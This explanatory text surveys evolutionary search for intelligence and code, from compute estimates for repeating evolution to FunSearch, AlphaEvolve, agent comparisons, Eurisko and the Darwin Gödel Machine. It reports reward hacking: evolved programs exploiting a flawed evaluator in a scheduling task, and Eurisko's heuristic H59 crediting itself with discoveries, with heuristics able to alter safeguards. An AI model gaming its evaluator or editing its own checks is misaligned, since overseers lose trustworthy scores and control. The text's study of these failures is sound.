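Timing also suggests that evolution did not need many extremely improbable steps to get from the first nervous systems to humans. Nervous systems appeared roughly 600 million years ago, and Earth may stay habitable for about another billion years. Suppose there were *n* such steps, each of which would normally take much longer than those 1.6 billion years. On the rare planets where all of them happened in time, they would be scattered at random through the period. The chance that they all fell in the first 600 million years would be (0.6 ÷ 1.6)ⁿ, which is 38 percent for one step but only 0.7 percent for five. There could still easily have been one such step, and one might be enough to defeat an attempt to repeat the process.

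### How much computation evolution used

Even if evolution was not especially lucky to produce intelligence, repeating it would take an enormous amount of computation. *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, reports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that computers would need more than a century of progress at the pace of Moore's law to match evolution. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates that simulating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total would be between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations.

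In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a central estimate of about 10⁴¹ operations to repeat natural evolution. Cotra assumed that all the nervous systems alive at a given time together performed about 10²⁵ operations per second, and that evolution took about a billion years.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to the research group Epoch AI. A computation of 10⁴¹ operations would be 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large.

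| Estimate for repeating evolution | Total operations | Gap from the largest known training run |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, low end | 3 × 10³⁸ | 11.8 powers of ten |
| Cotra, central estimate | 10⁴¹ | 14.3 powers of ten |
| Bostrom, high end | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 24.8 powers of ten |

Companies have probably done larger training runs without disclosing their size. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run in late 2026 would use about ten times as much computing as Grok 4's, which would reduce each gap by only one power of ten.

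If the fivefold growth continued, it would close a gap of 14.3 powers of ten in about 20 years. But much of that growth comes from spending more money, which can't continue for that long. If computing power doubled every two years and spending stayed the same, closing the gap would take about 95 years.

Larger data centers make little difference on this scale. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a full year at that site would provide about 5 × 10²⁸, still 12.3 powers of ten short of Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹. Energy is an even more obvious obstacle. At 10¹² operations per joule, roughly the efficiency of recent AI chips, 10⁴¹ operations would use as much energy as humanity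 now uses in more than 100 million years.

### What could change the gap

Repeating evolution could take more computation than these estimates suggest. They cover the activity of nervous systems but not the simulation of bodies and surroundings, and a creature needs an environment in which to demonstrate intelligence. They also cover only one successful attempt. If intelligence evolves on only one suitable planet in a million, people should expect to need about a million attempts, which would widen the central gap from 14.3 to 20.3 powers of ten. The selection effect makes it very hard to rule out such rarity.

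Natural evolution was a very inefficient search for intelligence. It selected for survival and reproduction, so most of the search went toward traits such as resisting disease and finding mates. A researcher could score problem-solving directly and stop testing weak candidates early. A smaller population might also be enough. Cotra's estimate assumes around 10²¹ creatures alive at a time, each with about as much computing power as a tiny worm. Reducing that to a billion would cut the computation required by a factor of 10¹² if progress per generation stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it would.

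Gradient descent also reduces the computation needed, because backpropagation calculates how every weight in a network should change, while an evolutionary algorithm gets only one score from each candidate it tests. Current AI systems already do much of the work that once required human intelligence, and training them took far less computation than any of the estimates for repeating evolution. They also learned from human-written text, so they did not have to rediscover language or mathematics.

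Researchers who want to evolve better AI can start from these systems, just as the search for Lion started from AdamW. They would then not need to repeat natural evolution, so the computation required to repeat it would not limit them. But the success of such a search would depend partly on the human knowledge already in the starting system, so natural evolution would be a poor guide to how far the search could go.

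## AlphaEvolve, and what evolution adds to a language model

Researchers can also put human knowledge into a search by having a language model write the variations. Crossover and mutation change a program without regard to what it does, so many of their changes make it worse. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human code, so its changes look more like those a programmer would try. An evolutionary coding agent combines such a model with an evaluator, whose scores determine which programs the search builds on.

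### FunSearch

Google DeepMind published FunSearch, an early system of this kind, in December 2023. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with no three on a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and a line that leaves one side of the grid comes back in on the other. With eight coordinates there are 6,561 points, far too many to try every combination. Mathematicians know the exact answer only for grids with up to six coordinates.

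People wrote most of the program, which starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that does not complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that assigns the priorities, starting with one that treated every point alike. Each prompt contained two earlier versions of the function, the worse one first, and the opening line of a third for the model to complete. The evaluator ran the new version and counted the points in the resulting set.

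FunSearch found a set of 512 points with eight coordinates each, while the largest set known before had 496. The search did not need anyone to understand its programs, but on a related problem the researchers read one of the evolved functions and noticed that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They used this symmetry to find even larger solutions.

FunSearch used about a million samples from a fast, relatively weak model. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, puts the cost of one FunSearch result at $800 to $1,400 for two million programs, or less than a tenth of a cent per program.

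### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses stronger models and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. It can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, while FunSearch changed at most 20 lines of a single function. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate its cycle with a program that trains a neural network to classify images:

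1. The program database holds earlier programs and their scores. AlphaEvolve draws one to improve, which classifies 86.2 percent of images correctly, and another for inspiration, which manages 79.6 percent.
2. AlphaEvolve puts both programs into a prompt, along with their scores, the user's instructions and a request for a new idea.
3. The language model replies with an edit that lists the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place. Here it doubles the network's blocks of layers from three to six and replaces the optimizer Adam with AdamW.
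4. The evaluator runs the edited program and measures the network's accuracy. Users can set up cheap tests first, so that bad candidates never reach the expensive ones.
5. Promising programs enter the database with their scores, and later prompts draw on them.

Random mutation would be very unlikely to make both of those changes at once and leave a program that still runs. The language model can make them together because people have written a lot about neural networks, including the advice that AdamW usually works better than Adam. AlphaEvolve's successes are therefore weaker evidence than Thompson's circuit that a search can succeed without human knowledge.

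The model still benefits from the loop, since it can build on changes that have already passed a test. AlphaEvolve needed 15 mutations to develop a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). That program found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent.

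### Savings in Google's own AI work

Some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries make it cheaper to build Gemini, the family of language models that writes AlphaEvolve's edits. Training a model involves multiplying very large matrices, which software divides into smaller pieces. Google DeepMind's original announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that a better way of dividing the matrices made one important routine, or kernel, 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. By Amdahl's law, that kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

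AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources, and it had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced it. Engineers could read the rule, predict what it would do and fix it, which was part of its appeal. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit as well, and Google included the change in a forthcoming version of its TPU chip after checking that the circuit still gave correct answers.

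By May 2026, chip designers at Google were using AlphaEvolve regularly. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update on the project, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. It cut the extra writing to storage in Spanner, one of Google's main databases, by 20 percent.

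Companies outside Google have reported larger gains. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's code probably had more room for improvement than Gemini's, which Google's engineers already had strong reasons to tune.

Small savings add up. After *n* successive savings of 1 percent, training costs 0.99ⁿ of the original amount, so about 69 of them would halve it. At one a month, that would take almost six years. Cheaper training might also speed up the search for the next saving. If each saving made the next round 1 percent shorter, the 69 rounds would take as long as 50 at the original pace, or a little over four years. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the human work in each round speeds up along with the training.

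To halve the cost in a month, Google would need more than two such savings a day. It would also have to keep finding them in new places, because the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up now takes up only about 4 percent of training time. The 2026 update lists many new uses but no further reduction in Gemini's training time, so it gives little evidence of how quickly the savings are accumulating.

Lowering Gemini's cost also does not necessarily improve the model. Google could spend the savings on more training, which might produce a model that finds improvements more easily. The savings are a real contribution by an AI system to building its successor, but neither announcement compares how well successive versions of Gemini find such improvements, which an ignition test would measure.

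### What people supply

People give AlphaEvolve a starting program, background information and, most importantly, an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) states that the user typically provides the evaluator. This is also true of the commercial version. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google provides the models, the program database and the software that assembles prompts, while customers are responsible for the evaluator because what counts as a good solution depends on their business.

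Using AlphaEvolve on code for encrypted computing took the same kind of preparation, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. A programmer had to supply instructions based on expert advice, a first version of the code and a way to score the results.

Some problems come with a clear score. Google DeepMind could set up most of its mathematical experiments in a few hours, since a question about the largest possible set already specifies what to maximize. For other problems, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. They often discovered important details only after seeing early results, so they could not write a complete evaluator in advance and leave AlphaEvolve to run unattended.

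The search may therefore have to pause between runs while people work out why the best-scoring program isn't what they wanted. Novikov and colleagues also exclude problems that require manual experiments, since no program can score the candidates.

### One budget, several ways to spend it

AlphaEvolve combines a capable language model, automatic tests and an evolving population, so we can't tell from its results alone how much the population contributes. When Novikov and colleagues removed evolution by always giving the model the same starting program, the system did worse. This shows that building on earlier improvements helps, but a model could also do that by repeatedly revising a single program, without keeping a population.

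Other researchers have built open-source versions of AlphaEvolve. OpenEvolve reimplements it, and ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, aims to need fewer samples. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced another system, which beat both on six of nine problems with matched budgets. All three systems are evolutionary, so the comparison does little to show whether evolution is worth the resources it uses.

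A better test gives evolution and simpler methods the same budget. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, using ALE-Bench, a set of 40 problems from programming contests. In one, a program plans the patrol route of a car with a camera. No exact solution is known for such problems, so contestants compete for the best score. Each method could see its results on five public test cases, and the researchers then scored its final program on hidden ones.

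Every method used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could spend 600,000 tokens per problem. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and this many cost about four dollars. The methods spent them differently:

- ShinkaEvolve kept an archive of up to 40 programs and included several of them in each prompt.
- Best-of-N wrote every program from scratch and submitted the one that did best on the public tests.
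- Independent refinement wrote a program, revised it up to five times in response to its test results, then started again from scratch.
- Sequential refinement kept revising in one continuous chain.
- AIDE built a tree of drafts and revisions, always extending the most promising one.
- FlashEvolve, the researchers' own method, also worked through short series of revisions, but usually started a new series from the best program so far.

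| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 27 | 1,402 |
| Best-of-N | 96 | 1,426 |
| AIDE | 47 | 1,429 |
| Sequential refinement | 36 | 1,458 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1,542 |
| Independent refinement | 54 | 1,560 |

The scores use the contest site AtCoder's scale for rating human performance. With three runs per method, a difference of less than about 60 points could easily be due to chance. ShinkaEvolve therefore did about as well as writing programs from scratch, while independent refinement finished more than 130 points ahead of both. In a separate experiment with 50 public test cases and slightly more lenient scoring, OpenEvolve tested 26 programs per problem and scored about 200 points below independent refinement and FlashEvolve.

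Best-of-N tested the most programs but never used the results to guide later attempts. ShinkaEvolve did, but it could run only a few tests. Independent refinement did reasonably well both in how many programs it tested and in how it used the results.

### Why an archive costs so much

A language model processes its whole prompt each time it writes a program, and users pay for both input and output tokens. The programs that ShinkaEvolve included for inspiration filled almost half of a typical prompt. About a fifth of its requests for a change failed to produce a program that the evaluator could test. The budget came to about 6,000 tokens per program tested for best-of-N, 11,000 for independent refinement and 22,000 for ShinkaEvolve.

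Using a population takes much less computation in genetic programming than it does when a language model must read part of the population before every change. Koza's computer held 640,000 circuits in memory, and crossover handles only two of them at a time.

The budget spent on reading explains only part of the gap, because ShinkaEvolve also gained less from each program it tested. When Xu and colleagues doubled its budget, it tested 47 programs per problem but still scored 108 points lower than FlashEvolve, which had tested 39 on the original budget.

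FlashEvolve's own refinements did not clearly help. Starting from the best program so far raised the score by 41 points over starting from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance, and removing FlashEvolve's other special rules made no clear difference. The gains came from revising a program in response to its test results. Because the researchers found no clear advantage for the method they had designed, bias in its favor is less of a worry.

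The comparison with ShinkaEvolve held up on 36 problems from another benchmark and on ten newer contests. The comparison with best-of-N is less certain, because FlashEvolve's lead was too small to be reliable on either set, and most of its lead on ALE-Bench came from ten problems that the researchers had used during development. They also tested the archive-based methods with only one language model, on a budget far below what a company might spend on an important problem.

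### Counting tokens instead of programs

Researchers usually compare evolutionary coding agents by how many programs each one proposes, which ignores the extra tokens used by longer prompts. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve on five tasks. The last two systems adjust their search strategy as they go. Each proposal from these systems used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while writing a program from scratch used between 4,000 and 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution roughly six times the token budget.

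With equal numbers of tokens, evolution won by 5 percent or less in 11 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and narrowly lost in one. It won by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn triangle problem. The goal in that problem is to place points so that the smallest triangle between any three of them is as large as possible. Small adjustments to a good arrangement can keep improving it, so building on earlier work helps.

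The change from programs to tokens reduced evolution's average advantage from 9 percent to 7 percent, a smaller difference than the paper's title suggests. That advantage was already small on most tasks, even with six times the budget.

Checking what the winning programs did made a much larger difference. In a task to schedule 300 database transactions, AdaEvolve's best program appeared to be five times as good as the best one written from scratch. It got its score by scheduling only three transactions, and the evaluator accepted it. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the advantage dropped to 2 percent. In the worst run on this task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same trick.

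Evolution is especially good at spreading such tricks, because a program that exploits a flaw in the evaluator gets a high score and is then used as an example for later programs. A stronger language model may find the flaw sooner. People therefore have to examine the winning programs as well as write the evaluator, which adds human work at the end of an otherwise automatic run.

### What the agents change

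A higher score can come from a new idea or from adjusting the numbers in an old one. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and sorted every change into one or more of nine types. The most common type was adjusting a program's numerical settings. Changes that added an outside software library, made the code more efficient or changed the program's overall structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score.

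To see how much the adjustments mattered, the researchers took programs from partway through runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimization method, using only 24 tests per program. They compared 15 tuned programs with the best program evolution had found by the end of the same run, and 13 did at least as well. In one run on a version of the Heilbronn problem, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while a program from earlier in the run scored 0.886 after tuning.

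Evolution had still produced the structure of those programs, so tuning could not have replaced the whole search, but it could have done much of the later part far more efficiently. The Heilbronn result also suggests that some of evolution's advantage over independent sampling on that problem may come from tuning numbers, which ordinary software does without a language model.

The agents also repeated themselves. About 30 percent of the lines of code they added were identical to lines that an ancestor of the same program had deleted, and the share grew during nearly every run. Language models therefore waste effort differently from genetic programming, which wastes it on code that has no effect, as in Langdon's experiments.

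Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs could be reproduced. They took the prompts that had led to 36 new best programs and ran each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but a typical new attempt got 76 percent of the original score. Much of the gain therefore came from the prompt, and the rest came from luck.

### Letting the agent run the search

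ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve choose which programs the language model sees. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose instead. Its coding agent keeps every earlier program and idea in a database outside the prompt. The agent chooses which entries to read, runs its own experiments and decides when to submit a program to the evaluator. When the agent stalls, or its session record becomes too long to reread efficiently, a new session starts with a fresh prompt and the same database.

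The agent was tested on a programming exercise from Anthropic, in which the goal is to complete a calculation in as few simulated processor steps as possible. All the systems used Claude Opus 5. CORAL is an earlier system that also lets agents run the search.

| System | Steps needed after spending $25 | After $50 | After $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
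| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the other systems did with $100. CORAL is also run by an agent but finished behind EvoX, which is evolutionary, so putting the agent in charge is not enough by itself. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute much of the difference between AgentDiscover and CORAL to how the two systems manage memory. Each figure comes from a single run, but AgentDiscover also had the best average on all nine tasks that the researchers ran repeatedly.

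AgentDiscover's programs would have finished first against the original competitors in each of five past programming contests. OpenEvolve's programs, produced with the same model and budget, would have finished between first and 37th.

AgentDiscover still uses parts of evolution. It keeps a large collection of past programs, selects among them and relies on an evaluator. In three of the eight sessions that the researchers examined, the agent queried the database for the best program for each idea, which is a standard way to preserve variety in an evolutionary algorithm. The agent could use this method when it seemed useful and ignore it otherwise.

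This freedom is expensive. In those sessions, the agent spent an average of about four dollars before submitting its first program, as much as Xu and colleagues allowed for an entire problem. The two studies therefore cover very different budgets. Short rounds of revision work well with a few dollars, while $100 gives a capable agent time to study what has already failed.

AgentDiscover also shows how a better language model could improve a design loop. A better model writes better variations in a fixed evolutionary search, and in AgentDiscover it can also make better decisions about what to try next. But people still design the database, the instructions and the evaluator, and unlike AIDE², the agent does not rewrite the code that runs the search.

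### The case for keeping a population

Evolution's advantage might have grown in longer comparisons. In the runs that Oved and colleagues studied, writing more programs from scratch had almost stopped helping. Doubling the number of programs improved the result by less than 4 percent on every task, and not at all on one. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, after using only about a fifth of the recorded runs.

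This is a good argument against best-of-N but a weaker one against refinement, which also keeps improving. ShinkaEvolve gained 54 points when Xu and colleagues doubled its budget, and FlashEvolve gained 45 from the same doubling on a subset of ten problems. The problems differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they give no sign that evolution was about to catch up.

Evolution is also easy to run in parallel. FunSearch typically ran 15 copies of its language model and 150 evaluators at once, while someone revising a single program must wait for each test before starting the next revision. Smith points out that running in parallel matters most when tests are slow. Independent refinement has the same advantage, however, because separate attempts don't have to wait for one another. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that four agents working together reached good solutions sooner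 than one agent did, but at about the same total cost.

A population can also protect a search from committing to a bad idea. FunSearch divided its programs into groups, called islands, which evolved independently. It periodically emptied the worst half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of a good program from one of the surviving islands. This lets several approaches develop before the best one takes over.

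FlashEvolve, which lacks such protection, scored zero in 9 of 18 runs on one contest problem because it kept returning to a first program that had passed none of the public tests. ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve found working programs for that problem. So did independent refinement, which gets its variety by starting over and needs no archive.

The price of testing is a better reason to count programs instead of tokens. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can reasonably spend about 100 hours of computing on a single test, which comes to $100 at a dollar an hour. An evolutionary proposal might use 18,000 more tokens than a program written from scratch, but at the prices in Xu's study these cost only about 12 cents. When tests are that expensive, it makes sense to spend far more on choosing each candidate.

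By that measure, evolution looks much better than best-of-N in Xu's results, since ShinkaEvolve got about the same score with fewer than a third as many tests. But evolution does not look better than refinement. FlashEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve even when ShinkaEvolve tested more programs.

Smith's own experiment points in the same direction. Smith built an agent to write software that finds patterns in DNA. The agent followed the scientific method, forming hypotheses and predicting results before each change. Seven of ten versions of the agent's loop failed to beat repeated sampling from the same model, and the full version did worse than sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. Smith concludes that language models mostly recombine what they learned in training, and that AlphaEvolve's builders were right to rely on populations and outside selection. But the best version of the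 loop gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt, which is good evidence for testing and revising but much weaker evidence for keeping a population.

### Hundreds of results from single prompts

OpenAI obtained many mathematical results in October 2026 without an evolutionary search around the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent. If each group represents one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven of the problems.

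A single prompt can still involve a lot of searching. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, gives OpenAI's estimate that each result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use. In that time a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again many times. The model may propose and test ideas within its own reasoning, with no separate program choosing which attempts to build on.

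The problems also differ from most of AlphaEvolve's. An evaluator that only checks whether a proof is correct cannot give partial credit to one that is nearly right. Evolution needs that partial credit, as Thompson found when an all-or-nothing measure of his circuit's output failed. OpenAI's results therefore do not show that a single prompt would have matched AlphaEvolve at finding a faster kernel or a better schedule.

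Even so, each result has needed less search outside the model as models have improved. FunSearch took about a million samples, AlphaEvolve takes thousands, and OpenAI's model often took one long attempt. The problems and the computing per sample also changed, so the numbers do not measure a single trend, but they suggest that much of the progress since 2023 came from better language models. Neither FunSearch nor AlphaEvolve rewrites the model or the search procedure it uses.

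## Programs that rewrite their own search methods: Eurisko, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE²

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, ran into the limits of a fixed search procedure in the 1970s. His program AM explored mathematics, starting from 115 concepts in set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what to try next. One heuristic, to look for extreme examples, led AM from divisors to prime numbers. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that after AM's first 200 discoveries, the share of new concepts worth keeping fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and by then AM was working on arithmetic.

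Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could search for better heuristics as well as better concepts. Two recent systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE², apply a similar idea to the harness, the code around a language model. All three produced real improvements, but it is much less clear whether the improved versions were better at finding the next improvement.

### Eurisko's rules about rules

Eurisko stored every concept as a record with labeled slots (Lenat, *EURISKO*, 1983). The record for a weapon in a war game, for example, had slots for its range and its worth, a number from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics were stored the same way, so a heuristic for modifying concepts could also modify other heuristics.

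In one case, Eurisko followed a heuristic that recommended generalizing anything that had often worked. It applied this to another heuristic, H12, which began with a quick test of whether it might be relevant. Eurisko changed the "and" joining the test's conditions to "or". The new version passed the test much more often but was relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

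Testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because Eurisko might have to create and test a dozen concepts to find out whether the heuristic helped. Lenat also stored the program's main control loop as records so that Eurisko could rewrite it. Those rewrites always caused bugs, so in practice the top level of the search stayed as Lenat had written it.

### The Traveller tournaments

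Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Each ship has about 50 parameters and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody could test every design. The game's designers had concluded from a mathematical model that about 20 huge ships would be best. Lenat gave Eurisko a similar fleet to start from.

Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. The changes were random at first, but patterns emerged, such as an advantage for heavier armor, and Eurisko turned them into heuristics that guided later changes. In this limited sense, the search improved its own method of producing variations. Lenat found that a separate simulation of animal evolution made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed rapidly with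 learned heuristics.

After some 10,000 simulated battles and 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. A typical opponent at the 1981 national tournament had 20 ships with enormous guns. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko's fleet lost 15 ships and the opponent lost 5. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the opponent had one. The fleet won the tournament, although Lenat had never played the game.

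Eurisko's search used the tournament rules as its evaluator, and many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes in them. In Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 dropped to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real naval design.

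The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that a week would not have been long enough for Eurisko to find a winning fleet in 1981. A week was enough in 1982 because many of the heuristics from the first year still applied, and Eurisko won again. The organizers then asked Lenat not to come back.

The faster second search is the best evidence that Eurisko became better at improving its designs. But it is only one comparison, and Lenat had also gained a year's experience. Most of what Eurisko had learned was about Traveller, so it might not have helped with a different subject.

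### Lenat's share of the work

Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand. Eurisko ran overnight, and each morning he removed heuristics that looked wrong and raised the worth of those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the first victory and Eurisko 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs, while he sometimes recognized the importance of an idea that the program had undervalued, and caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of computing time.

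Lenat reviewed Eurisko about once every 12 hours of machine time, so a faster computer would have run more battles between reviews but not added more reviews. Without him, Eurisko would eventually have corrected some of the errors he caught, but nobody measured how much longer that would have taken.

For four decades outsiders could not easily check this division of labor, because Lenat's files were password-protected in an archive of old Stanford computer data. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts how they became accessible after his death in 2023. A programmer using the name seveno4 has since published a version of Eurisko that runs on current computers, so researchers could now test how much the program can do by itself.

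### A rule that took credit for other discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat was excited until he found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko rewarded heuristics for the discoveries they had contributed to, so H59's worth kept rising although it contributed nothing.

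This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. It is especially hard to prevent in a program that rewrites itself. Eurisko's heuristics had access to all of its code, so they could have changed any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually put a small part of the code out of their reach.

Eurisko could no longer improve the protected code, but without that protection, the worth it assigned to a heuristic would have been a poor measure of the heuristic's usefulness. Later self-rewriting systems also keep some part of the evaluation fixed, so people still decide what counts as an improvement.

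Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that Eurisko should delete them. It was one of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted, because it was machine-made too.

### Why Eurisko's progress stalled

Eurisko did much worse in mathematics than in Traveller. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting. It also produced 11 valuable heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that people had explored elementary mathematics too thoroughly for a program to find much that was new.

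Lenat also gave a deeper explanation, starting with why AM had worked. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematics. The code for "a set whose members are all sets" was a couple of lines long, and replacing "set" with "list" produced "a list whose members are all lists", which is also a sensible idea. Small changes therefore often produced meaningful concepts, even though AM made them without regard to what the code meant. As the definitions grew to half a page, the same kinds of changes mostly produced nonsense.

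At first, some of Eurisko's heuristics took up more than a page of code, and changing a few symbols in a heuristic almost always made it useless. Lenat gradually divided them into smaller pieces with specific purposes, such as a slot for what to print at the end. The average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to produce good heuristics. It could create new kinds of slots itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but most of the redesign was human work over six years.

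If Lenat was right, a program that searches for better search methods also has to keep finding better ways to represent them. Otherwise its successes make its code longer and harder to improve, which slows progress. Language models have since reduced this problem because they can make sensible changes to a page of code without anyone first dividing it into three-line pieces.

Eurisko's other weakness was that each new subject required many hand-written concepts and heuristics. According to LessWrong's page on Eurisko, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem close, but no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed.

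### The Gödel machine and why researchers replaced proof with testing

Eurisko kept a new heuristic if it seemed to work. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter standard for a theoretical program called the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that the machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it proves that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Expected utility is the machine's average score on its goal across possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

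The machine would have to prove that making the change gives a higher expected score than leaving its code alone. That score covers everything the machine does afterward, including its later rewrites, so the proof requirement would rule out a change that helped with its current task but made it worse at improving itself.

Nobody can prove this about a practical AI system. Suppose a programming agent gains a tool that runs tests on its code. The tool might help, or it might confuse the language model, depending on how the model learned to use tools and which tasks it is given. No known set of axioms describes these factors well enough to prove whether the tool would help.

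*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the proof with a test. The system rewrites the code of a programming agent and measures the result on a set of programming tasks. Testing makes the idea practical but gives up the guarantee about the future, because the score measures only how well an agent does on those tasks. Jeff Clune, whose 2019 paper proposed using search to design AI, was one of the senior researchers.

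### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The process starts with one simple agent. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a harness with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The model never changes. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
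2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The evaluator tests the new agent on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. The most promising agents face 200 tasks in total.

An agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. This matters because a useful change may lower the score at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

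After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the share rose from 14 to 38 percent on the 50 tasks used during the search, but the best agent solved only 30.7 percent of the full benchmark. Part of the gap probably arises because a search that picks the highest of many scores on a small test tends to pick an agent whose score was partly luck.

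The first agent could view or replace only whole files. Later agents could view selected lines and replace a short piece of text, and they also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. An experienced engineer would probably have thought of these changes. The best agent was roughly level with good open-source agents that people had designed, but still behind the best commercial ones.

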